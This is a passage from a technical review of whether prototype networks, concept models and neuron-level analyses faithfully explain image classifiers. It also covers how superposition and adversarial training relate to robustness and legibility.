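PIP-Net represents each prototype by one number in a grid vector instead of a stored vector, and the user sees the training patches where that number is highest. The weights linking prototypes to classes are all positive, so finding a prototype can only add to a class's score.

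### Similar to the network but not to the eye

The explanation "this looks like that" assumes that patches with similar feature vectors look similar to a person, and vice versa. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that both assumptions can fail in ProtoPNet.

In one experiment, researchers used PGD to move a prototype's match to the wrong place without changing the network's answer. For example, the network had correctly matched a prototype of a head to a bird's head, but after the researchers added noise with epsilon at 8/255, the network found an even better match on the bird's stomach. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each, and counted the attack as a success if any of the five matches moved. It succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs for one version of ProtoPNet and 93.0%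 for another.

Adversarial training lowered these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

These networks were also vulnerable to ordinary attacks. Under PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy was 0% without adversarial training and 15.8% and 24.2% with it. Prototypes therefore offer no protection by themselves. The figures don't show whether they helped at all, because Hoffmann and colleagues didn't train matching networks without prototypes. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that prototype networks were about as vulnerable as ordinary ones in digital tests of classifiers for ballot marks. Both mostly resisted the attacks when the ballots were printed and scanned.

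In their other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. Such differences in compression can arise by accident when a training set combines pictures from two sources. The table shows accuracy on test photographs with the same compression as in training and on the original test photographs.

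| Underlying network | Compressed as in training | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had evidently learned to identify species from the compression traces. But their explanations still showed patches of birds, such as a wing matched to a wing, so a user would have had no reason to suspect this. Compressing randomly chosen training pictures from all species restored accuracy on the original pictures to between 76% and 78% and made the similarity scores steadier, but didn't fully solve the problem.

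This failure is more worrying than the misplaced head, because the matched patches look right. A patch shows everything at one place in a picture, including color, shape, texture and compression, but not which of these produced the match. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They worry most about fields such as medical imaging, where people may not know which features to expect and so can't easily spot a bad explanation.

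### Highlights in the wrong place

The highlighted region may also be wrong. To draw it, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the image and puts a box around the highest values. This treats each cell as a summary of the pixels beneath it, but a cell's receptive field can cover the entire image, as it does in ResNet-50.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They blacked out up to 2% of a picture, starting with the pixels the highlight ranked most important, and recorded how much of the similarity score was left, which should be little if the highlight is good. They compared the standard method with PRP, which traces the score back through the network's layers to the pixels, and with a random choice of pixels. They also counted highlights with less than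 5% of their area on the bird. The table covers test pictures from CUB-200, with ResNet-50 as the underlying network.

| Measure and method | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score left, standard highlight | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Share of score left, PRP | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Share of score left, random pixels | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highlights on background, standard | 8.8% | 51.9% |
| Highlights on background, PRP | 8.0% | 0.5% |

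For ProtoTree, the standard highlight was hardly better than choosing pixels at random. It made the network appear to rely on branches and sky in about half of all matches, although the pixels that mattered most were nearly always at least partly on the bird. A bad highlight can therefore make a sound network look biased or hide a real bias. The standard method did better for ProtoPNet partly because the team had cropped that network's photographs to the bird, which left less background to highlight by mistake.

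Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) approached the problem from the other side in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They left the highlighted box untouched and used PGD to change only the pixels outside it, with the aim of lowering the similarity score. If the box really contained the evidence, this should have no effect. They measured the relative drop,

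$$\frac{s(x) - s(\bar{x})}{s(x)},$$

where $x$ is the original picture and $\bar{x}$ the altered one. In one example the score fell by 75%, as if the woodpecker head in the earlier example had dropped from 4.6 to about 1.2 while nobody touched the head. Of the four designs they tested, ProtoPNet was the most sensitive by most measures. TesNet, which compares vectors by projecting one onto another instead of by distance, was the least.

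This test uses deliberately harmful pixel changes, so it shows that the surroundings can control a match but doesn't measure how much they contributed to the match in the original picture. The blackout test gives more direct evidence of that contribution, though it also creates an unnatural image.

Both teams offer remedies. PRP can replace the standard highlight in a trained network. Sacha and colleagues instead change the training so that the network processes each picture twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and a penalty applies if the two similarity maps differ. Together with random masking of the training pictures, this reduced the problem in all four designs but lengthened training by about 40%.

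### Do the explanations help people?

A slightly misplaced explanation could still be useful. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested usefulness directly in *HIVE*, a set of experiments with 950 people recruited online. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with BagNet's contribution maps and GradCAM, which draws a heatmap of the regions that most influenced an ordinary network's prediction.

The experimenters chose bird species because few people can identify them unaided, and they hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

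In the agreement task, a participant saw one answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. In the distinction task, the participant saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The distinction results in the table are for photographs that the networks had classified correctly.

| Explanation | Correct answers that people believed | Wrong answers that people believed | Correct species picked out of four |
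|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only a little. People believed correct answers about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The gap was about as large for BagNet (18 points) and much smaller for ProtoTree (3 points). An explanation of any kind tended to make people trust the answer, which Kim and colleagues describe as confirmation bias.

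In the distinction task, the heatmaps of an ordinary network helped people more than either kind of prototype. That comparison is rough, because each method needed its own display. The ProtoPNet display left out the similarity scores, and for ProtoTree, participants made only the last two decisions in the tree. People's judgments of which patches matched differed from ProtoTree's, and this seems a likelier reason for its poor result than unfamiliarity with decision trees. The correlation between their similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was only 0.06, while they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly.

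An explanation is most useful when the network is wrong. On photographs the network misclassified, people picked the correct species 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet, both close to the rate expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues didn't run this test on the prototype networks.

They also tested legibility directly by asking people which species the network had chosen, but again only for GradCAM and BagNet. On misclassified photographs, people answered correctly 53.6% of the time with GradCAM and 30.0% with BagNet. BagNet's maps add up exactly to its answer, and a person only has to find the map with the strongest total, so an exact explanation can evidently still be hard to read.

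People still valued the explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations for low-risk uses only if it were 6.2 points more accurate, and for high-risk uses only if it were 10.9 points more accurate.

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticized HIVE for asking people to rate similarity on a fine scale, hiding the scores, and using boxes that can cover more than the matching region. They ran a larger study of six prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and cats and dogs, using outlines that followed the matching regions.

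Participants accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 95.2% of TesNet's as evidence for what the picture showed. But they judged a prototype similar to its matching region only 40.4% of the time for ProtoPNet and 43.0% for TesNet, which had the best result of any network. A prototype can therefore be clear in itself and still be a poor explanation of a particular picture.

Davoodi and colleagues showed people the ten strongest matches and asked them to guess the network's answer. People were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, which seems to contradict HIVE, but they could guess without comparing any patches. The test showed a class number and a confidence level beside each prototype, so a participant could look for the number that appeared most often. The test also used only pictures for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer. The 96% figure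 thus shows that people can follow the simple arithmetic of the final vote, but not that they understand what produced the individual votes.

Some designs need more than ten prototypes to reach most of their answers. For ProtoPool, in which species share prototypes, only 12% of answers on CUB-200 stayed the same when the network kept just its ten strongest matches. For the other 88%, an explanation with ten patches would leave out evidence that the network needed.

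### Recognizing birds with pictures of cars

If prototypes explain how a network recognizes birds, replacing them with unrelated pictures should greatly reduce its accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested this in *Birds look like cars*. They trained ProtoViT on CUB-200, replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs, and trained the network a little more so its weights could adapt. The table shows accuracy on birds.

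| Underlying transformer | Prototypes from birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

The best network lost only 1.5 points, even though its explanations for bird species now consisted of headlights, doors and windows. In the DeiT-Small version, a bird's eye matched a car headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Some of the pairs shared an obvious color, such as blue feathers and blue paint, so a person looking for a reason for the match could often find one.

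A simplified version of the network shows why this is possible. Suppose that each prototype is a single vector, and that its similarity to a bird's features $z$ is the product $p_j \cdot z$. Then the score of species $k$ is

$$S_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,(p_j \cdot z) = \Big(\sum_j w_{kj}\,p_j\Big)\cdot z.$$

Only the weighted sum in the brackets affects the answer. If the prototypes point in enough different directions, suitable weights can produce almost any sum, whether the prototypes come from birds or from cars. The prototypes then serve as reference points for classifying an image, and they needn't resemble anything in it. The formula illustrates the result but doesn't prove it, because ProtoViT also combines several patches and keeps the best match.

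The swap shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a network's prototypes are meaningful, since a network can be nearly as accurate with prototypes that plainly aren't. This doesn't mean the prototypes are misleading in a network trained without tampering, where they come from the correct species and many of the matches look sensible. Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who can influence a prototype network's training can tamper with it in ways that its explanations don't reveal.

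### Training for visual similarity

PIP-Net addresses the gap between feature vectors and human vision more directly than ProtoPNet does. Before it learns to classify, it practices on two altered copies of each picture, for example with different colors or cropping, and learns to give corresponding patches the same code. If $z'$ and $z''$ are the codes of one patch in the two copies, the loss is

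$$-\log(z' \cdot z'').$$

The numbers in each code are probabilities that add up to 1. With two prototypes, the loss is about 0.2 if a patch has the code $(0.9, 0.1)$ in both copies, and about 1.7 if it has $(0.9, 0.1)$ in one copy and $(0.1, 0.9)$ in the other. A second term pushes the network to use all its prototypes, because otherwise it could make the first term small by giving every patch in every picture the same code.

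This training should help with problems like JPEG compression if the altered copies include such changes. It mainly teaches the network to give the same code to patches that look alike to a person. But users need the converse, that patches with the same code look alike, and the second term encourages this only indirectly, by spreading patches over more prototypes.

PIP-Net's designers also meant it to give no answer when a picture contains none of its prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce this. Their PIP-Nets, trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays, treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and always gave an answer.

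### Benchmarks for explanations

Researchers now have better ways to evaluate explanations than picking good examples. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) applied 22 measures, 13 of them new, to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. Their datasets go beyond the usual birds and cars. One has different backgrounds in training and testing, which can reveal prototypes that depend on the background. In another, the networks have to identify visible attributes of animals instead of species. They released the code, so designers of new networks can run the same tests.

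Automatic measures still need a standard to compare an explanation with, and photographs rarely provide one because nobody knows which pixels a network used. Pictures drawn by a program come closer to providing one, as SynDaCaTE did for capsules. FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests explanations part by part on artificial birds whose parts are known. A researcher can remove only the beak from a drawing and compare the change in the network's score with the importance that the explanation gave to the beak. Failing this test would be a clear warning about an explanation method, although passing it wouldn't guarantee that the method works on photographs.

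### Concepts with names

Concept bottleneck models avoid the question of what a patch means by giving each feature a name. They classify in two steps. The network first estimates a list of labeled concepts, such as "red crown" or "striped wing", and then works out the class from that list alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(f(x)), \qquad \hat{y} = h(\hat{c}),$$

where $f$ extracts features from the picture $x$, $g$ turns them into concept scores $\hat{c}$, and $h$ turns those into an answer $\hat{y}$. If the network wrongly reports a red crown, a user can correct that entry and see whether the answer changes. A prototype allows no such correction, because a patch showing a red crown could stand for the color, the shape of the head, or both.

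Not all concepts are parts. "Red crown" describes a property of a part, and "large" describes the whole bird. The original design also needs concept labels for every training picture. Newer versions generate the list of concepts automatically, so they can be used on ImageNet.

Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models over prototype networks where security matters. Nobody can swap the concepts for pictures of cars, since they come from labels, and a person can check a named concept against the picture. This argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it. It also covers only the model's second step, which predicts the class from the concepts. The first step, which detects the concepts, is an ordinary network and could report "red crown" because of the background or because other features of the same species are visible. Kim and colleagues cite work by Margeloiu and others in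 which learned concepts didn't correspond to the real-world concepts they were named after. A concept's name can therefore be wrong, just as the part masks were when an attack made them mark a dog's head as a "reptile head".

### What an auditor needs to check

An auditor with access to the network can test each step between the displayed parts and the answer. For example, the explanation for "woodpecker" might show a matching head with a score of 4.6.

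1. **Location.** Black out the highlighted head, then restore it and change the rest of the picture. Only the first change should lower the score much.
2. **Content.** Change the color, texture or compression of the picture and see which change lowers the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe an existing method of this kind, which doesn't depend on accurate highlights because it alters the whole picture. What else the feature vector encodes is a matter for neuron-level analysis.
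3. **Completeness.** Recompute the answer using only the displayed prototypes. If it changes, the display leaves out evidence that decided the answer.
4. **Dependence on the prototypes.** Replace them with patches from unrelated pictures and retrain the weights. If accuracy survives, it can't count as evidence that the original prototypes were meaningful.
5. **Use by people.** Compare how well people predict the network's answers, including its wrong ones, with and without the explanation, and hide the class labels.

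The first four tests can be largely automated, but passing them doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful. BagNet would do well on location and completeness because of how it is built, yet people shown its maps could name its wrong answers only slightly more often than they would by guessing.

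## Parts that ordinary networks learn without part labels

A prototype network displays parts, but those parts may not explain its answer. Researchers have also looked for parts inside ordinary classifiers, which were not designed to represent them. Such a network might learn to detect wheels because wheels help it recognize cars. If it does, an auditor could study the parts the network actually uses, and a part-based design would need some other advantage to justify the extra effort.

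### A car detector made from wheels and windows

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, a conventional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They use "circuit" to mean a set of features and the connections between them.

One neuron in a fairly late layer responds to cars. Its connections to earlier layers show that it responds most when features there detect windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. The network therefore learned the parts of a car and their rough arrangement, which is what a structural description would contain.

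The same network appears to detect dog heads using something more like stored views. Over three layers, it keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to a head facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have just detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

Connections are better evidence than example pictures because they are the actual steps of the network's calculation. For neurons that detect curves, the team tested their explanation by setting the connections by hand to match it, and the new detectors behaved much like the originals. They describe no such test for the car or dog circuits. They examined only a few circuits in detail, so the results don't show how much of the network works this way.

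In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons, and it causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. These neurons make circuits hard to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relations.

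Learning part detectors evidently doesn't make a network robust. InceptionV1 learned them without adversarial training, so even a modest white-box attack would probably fool it, though Olah and colleagues ran no attacks.

### Describing neurons with logic

Studying neurons one at a time takes a lot of work. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) automated part of it. The paper tested the last 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes, using pictures in which people had labeled objects, parts and colors. For each neuron, a program searched for the combination of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched the places where the neuron responded most strongly.

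The match score is the number of pixels that the neuron and the formula both pick out, divided by the number that at least one of them picks out. If a neuron picks out 50 pixels, a formula picks out 70, and 40 are in both sets, the score is 40/80, or 0.5.

The average score was 0.059 with a single label and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that it responded to most kinds of sports field. Another matched "water or river, and not blue". Even the long formulas score low, so much of what the neurons do remains unexplained.

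Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Such judgments need a baseline, because people are good at finding patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Bolukbasi and others in which randomly chosen mixtures of neurons seemed to follow a coherent pattern about as often as individual neurons did.

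The network was more accurate on pictures that activated easily described neurons, with a correlation of 0.31. In a second network, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, so accuracy was lower when easily described neurons were active. Those neurons detected shortcuts, such as the word "sleeping", which often appears in sentences that contradict the first one. A neuron can therefore be easy to understand because it does something crude. Finding such a neuron is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that the network is good.

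Both results are correlations across neurons within one network. They don't show that making neurons easier to describe would improve accuracy, and they don't concern robustness. Mu and Andreas went beyond correlation in another experiment, where they used the formulas to choose words or image patches to paste into an input and could change the networks' answers in predictable ways.

The method can't find a structural description, because it has no operators for relations such as "above". It also compares labels pixel by pixel, so "wheel AND window" would match almost nothing. The search may also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points this out and offers an algorithm that is certain to find it.

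### How training can merge features

Mixed features may make a network easier to fool as well as harder to understand. *Feature Averaging*, the study that linked finer labels to robustness, proves this for a simple case.

The proof assumes that the data form $k$ equally common clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are at right angles to one another, and each has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Each example is a center plus random noise. The network has one layer of trained units, half of which count toward one class and half toward the other. It starts with very small weights and learns from the class labels alone. The proof also requires the classes to have similar numbers of clusters and $d$ to be at least on the order of $k^{10}$.

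Under these conditions, gradient descent gives all the units for a class nearly the same weights, which point toward the average of that class's cluster centers. The network classifies almost every clean example correctly, but a change of length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$ can make it misclassify almost any of them. A network with a separate unit for each cluster would withstand changes on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, which are about $\sqrt{k}$ times larger.

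A made-up, noise-free example with two clusters in each class shows why. Suppose every animal is a bird or a cat, every vehicle is a car or a boat, and four numbers measure the evidence for bird, cat, car and boat, in that order. A typical bird is $(10, 0, 0, 0)$.

The averaging network compares bird plus cat with car plus boat. An attacker can shift the bird to $(7.5, -2.5, 2.5, 2.5)$, which gives both classes a total of 5, so the slightest further push changes the answer to "vehicle". The length of this change is

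$$\sqrt{4 \times 2.5^2} = 5.$$

A network with separate features could classify an image by its largest single number. After the same attack, the largest is still the 7.5 for "bird", so the network outputs "animal". To produce a tie, the attacker has to make the number for "car" or "boat" as large as the one for "bird". The nearest such point for "car" is $(5, 0, 5, 0)$, which is halfway to a typical car and requires a change of length 7.1.

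The gap widens as the number of clusters grows. With $k$ clusters split evenly between the classes, a change of length $10/\sqrt{k}$ can bring the averaging network to a tie, because the attacker can change every number slightly and the network adds up all the changes. With 100 clusters, that length is 1, while the network with separate features still withstands any change shorter than 7.1.

*Feature Averaging* also proves that training with gradient descent on cluster labels instead of class labels keeps the features apart. Cluster labels alone don't guarantee this. The paper describes another network that fits them almost perfectly and is still fragile, so the benefit depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

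The researchers also ran experiments on real pictures. In one, they divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two groups and another on all ten classes, then used both to predict which group a picture belonged to. The network trained on ten labels was more robust to PGD attacks. A similar test with odd and even handwritten digits gave the same result. Only the labels differed, so this is causal evidence that finer labels can improve robustness, even without adversarial training. It is weaker evidence that averaging was the reason, because finer labels could change a network in other ways.

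The theory may not extend to parts. It assigns each example to only one cluster, whereas a photograph of a bird usually shows several parts together, such as a head and a wing. The paper only conjectures that networks merge local features in a similar way. Coarse labels also can't be the whole explanation for fragility, because ordinary ImageNet networks learn 1,000 classes and still fail under small attacks. The part labels that Sitawarin and colleagues used gave no protection against attacks of size 8/255 without adversarial training.

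### More features than dimensions

Features can also mix because a network has more of them to represent than a layer has dimensions. A layer with $d$ dimensions can have only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly so. In what is called superposition, the network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store many more than $d$ features, and it can still tell them apart if few are active at once.

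The cost is interference between features. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and $h$ is the layer's total activity. The network then reads feature $j$ as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The interference with a feature is the sum of the other features' activations, each multiplied by its overlap with that feature. In a made-up example, "dog" overlaps with 400 other features by 0.1 each. A normal picture might activate five of them at a strength of 0.2, which adds 0.1 to the reading for "dog". An attacker who raises all 400 by 0.025 adds 1.0, perhaps as much as a real dog would.

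A network can have polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, without superposition, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains. For example, two features could have the directions $(0.7, 0.7)$ and $(0.7, -0.7)$ across two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. Polysemantic neurons make a network harder for a person to read, while an attacker could exploit overlapping directions.

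### Does superposition cause fragility?

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, can make small artificial networks easier to attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training, which makes networks harder to attack, reduced superposition. The evidence is causal because each experiment changed either superposition or robustness and measured the other, although making features rarer also changes the test data.

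In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled superposition by changing the number of dimensions available to distinguish classes. In their artificial task, a formula based on the overlaps between features predicted the best attack, and the attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attacks failed. In another test, when they kept one class at right angles to the rest, attacks on the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

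The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final step of vision transformers. An attack that changes the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raises or lowers the scores of unrelated classes such as "horse". The researchers checked whether the overlaps between classes in the narrow layer predicted these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The network with the two-dimensional layer classified poorly, with 59% accuracy on unattacked images compared with 89% for the network with the ten-dimensional layer.

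Strong side effects can also appear without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues penalized large weights more heavily during training, the network used fewer dimensions and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations show that attacks follow the overlaps, but not that removing the overlaps would stop the attacks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the transformers' robustness stayed low and roughly constant as the layer's width changed. If interference were their main weakness, a wider layer should have helped. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with ample capacity.

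Gorton and Lewis also studied full-sized networks, comparing ResNet-18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to approximate a layer's activity by combining a few features from a long list. The approximations were more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This is causal evidence that adversarial training changes the features. However, they didn't vary superposition directly to see whether robustness changed, so the comparison doesn't show that superposition had made the original networks fragile. The accuracy of the approximations is also only an indirect measure of superposition.

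Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that robustness can improve while superposition increases. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted the features. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has a 70% share and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

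Less superposition does not always mean more robustness. Adversarial training increased the number of features by up to 100% on two-class tasks but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 results could fit this pattern, since ImageNet is a hard task for a fairly small network.

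*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers a possible reason why adversarial training removes features. It used an artificial task with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, where the strong features were 30 times as large. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features in every version of the task, while ordinary training kept all 100 in some versions. This makes sense because a small change to the input can swamp a weak feature. But the experiment defined fragile features as weak ones, so it doesn't show which features a network trained on photographs would drop.

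Part labels should help if averaging is the problem, because they keep features apart, but they could do harm if crowding is the problem, because they give the network more things to represent in the same space. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose and the number of dimensions stayed the same. PartImageNet++ has about 3,300 kinds of part, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions. Perhaps the two effects partly cancel, which would fit the gain of only about one point on ImageNet, but nobody has measured superposition with and without part labels.

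Superposition might also explain why a separate output for each part gives so little protection. The wing and head outputs can be distinct even when the features that feed into them overlap.

### Robustness first, legibility second

Part-based designs try to make a network robust by giving it features that people understand. The effect may be stronger in the other direction, with training for robustness making features easier to understand. Gorton and Lewis cite a 2019 study by Engstrom and others as finding that adversarially trained networks have neurons that correspond much more clearly to human concepts. A plausible reason is that adversarial training favors features that survive small pixel changes, and these are more likely to depend on something large enough for a person to see.

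Researchers can compare matched networks trained with and without adversarial training, which gives causal evidence that this training changes the features. These comparisons don't prove that robustness itself makes features legible, because adversarial training has other effects, such as lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Bereska and colleagues also list earlier studies in which techniques that encourage cleaner explanations improved robustness, so the influence may run both ways.

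Features that look meaningful don't necessarily make the whole calculation easier to follow. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* by further training two copies of the language model GPT-2 Small on the same text, one with adversarial training and one without. Both copies completed sentences such as "After Ana and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to" with the right name more than 99% of the time.

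The adversarially trained copy had 26% fewer features active at the words that mattered for this task. Elimadi then measured how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections were needed to reproduce the behavior. The chosen connections kept their normal values, and the rest took their values from a sentence with the names swapped. Elimadi tried only a limited set of numbers of connections, so the counts are approximate.

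| Share of the behavior reproduced | Connections needed, ordinary training | Connections needed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A rough explanation was simpler for the ordinary model, but a nearly complete one took only an eighth as many connections for the adversarially trained model. The adversarially trained model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in other adversarially trained copies and with a second collection of text. An auditor looking for hidden behavior would usually want the nearly complete explanation, so this advantage matters, at least for this one task in a small language model. But Elimadi didn't test whether people could understand either circuit, and 2,000 connections are a lot to check by hand. The vision circuits that Olah and colleagues traced often had fewer than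 a dozen features.
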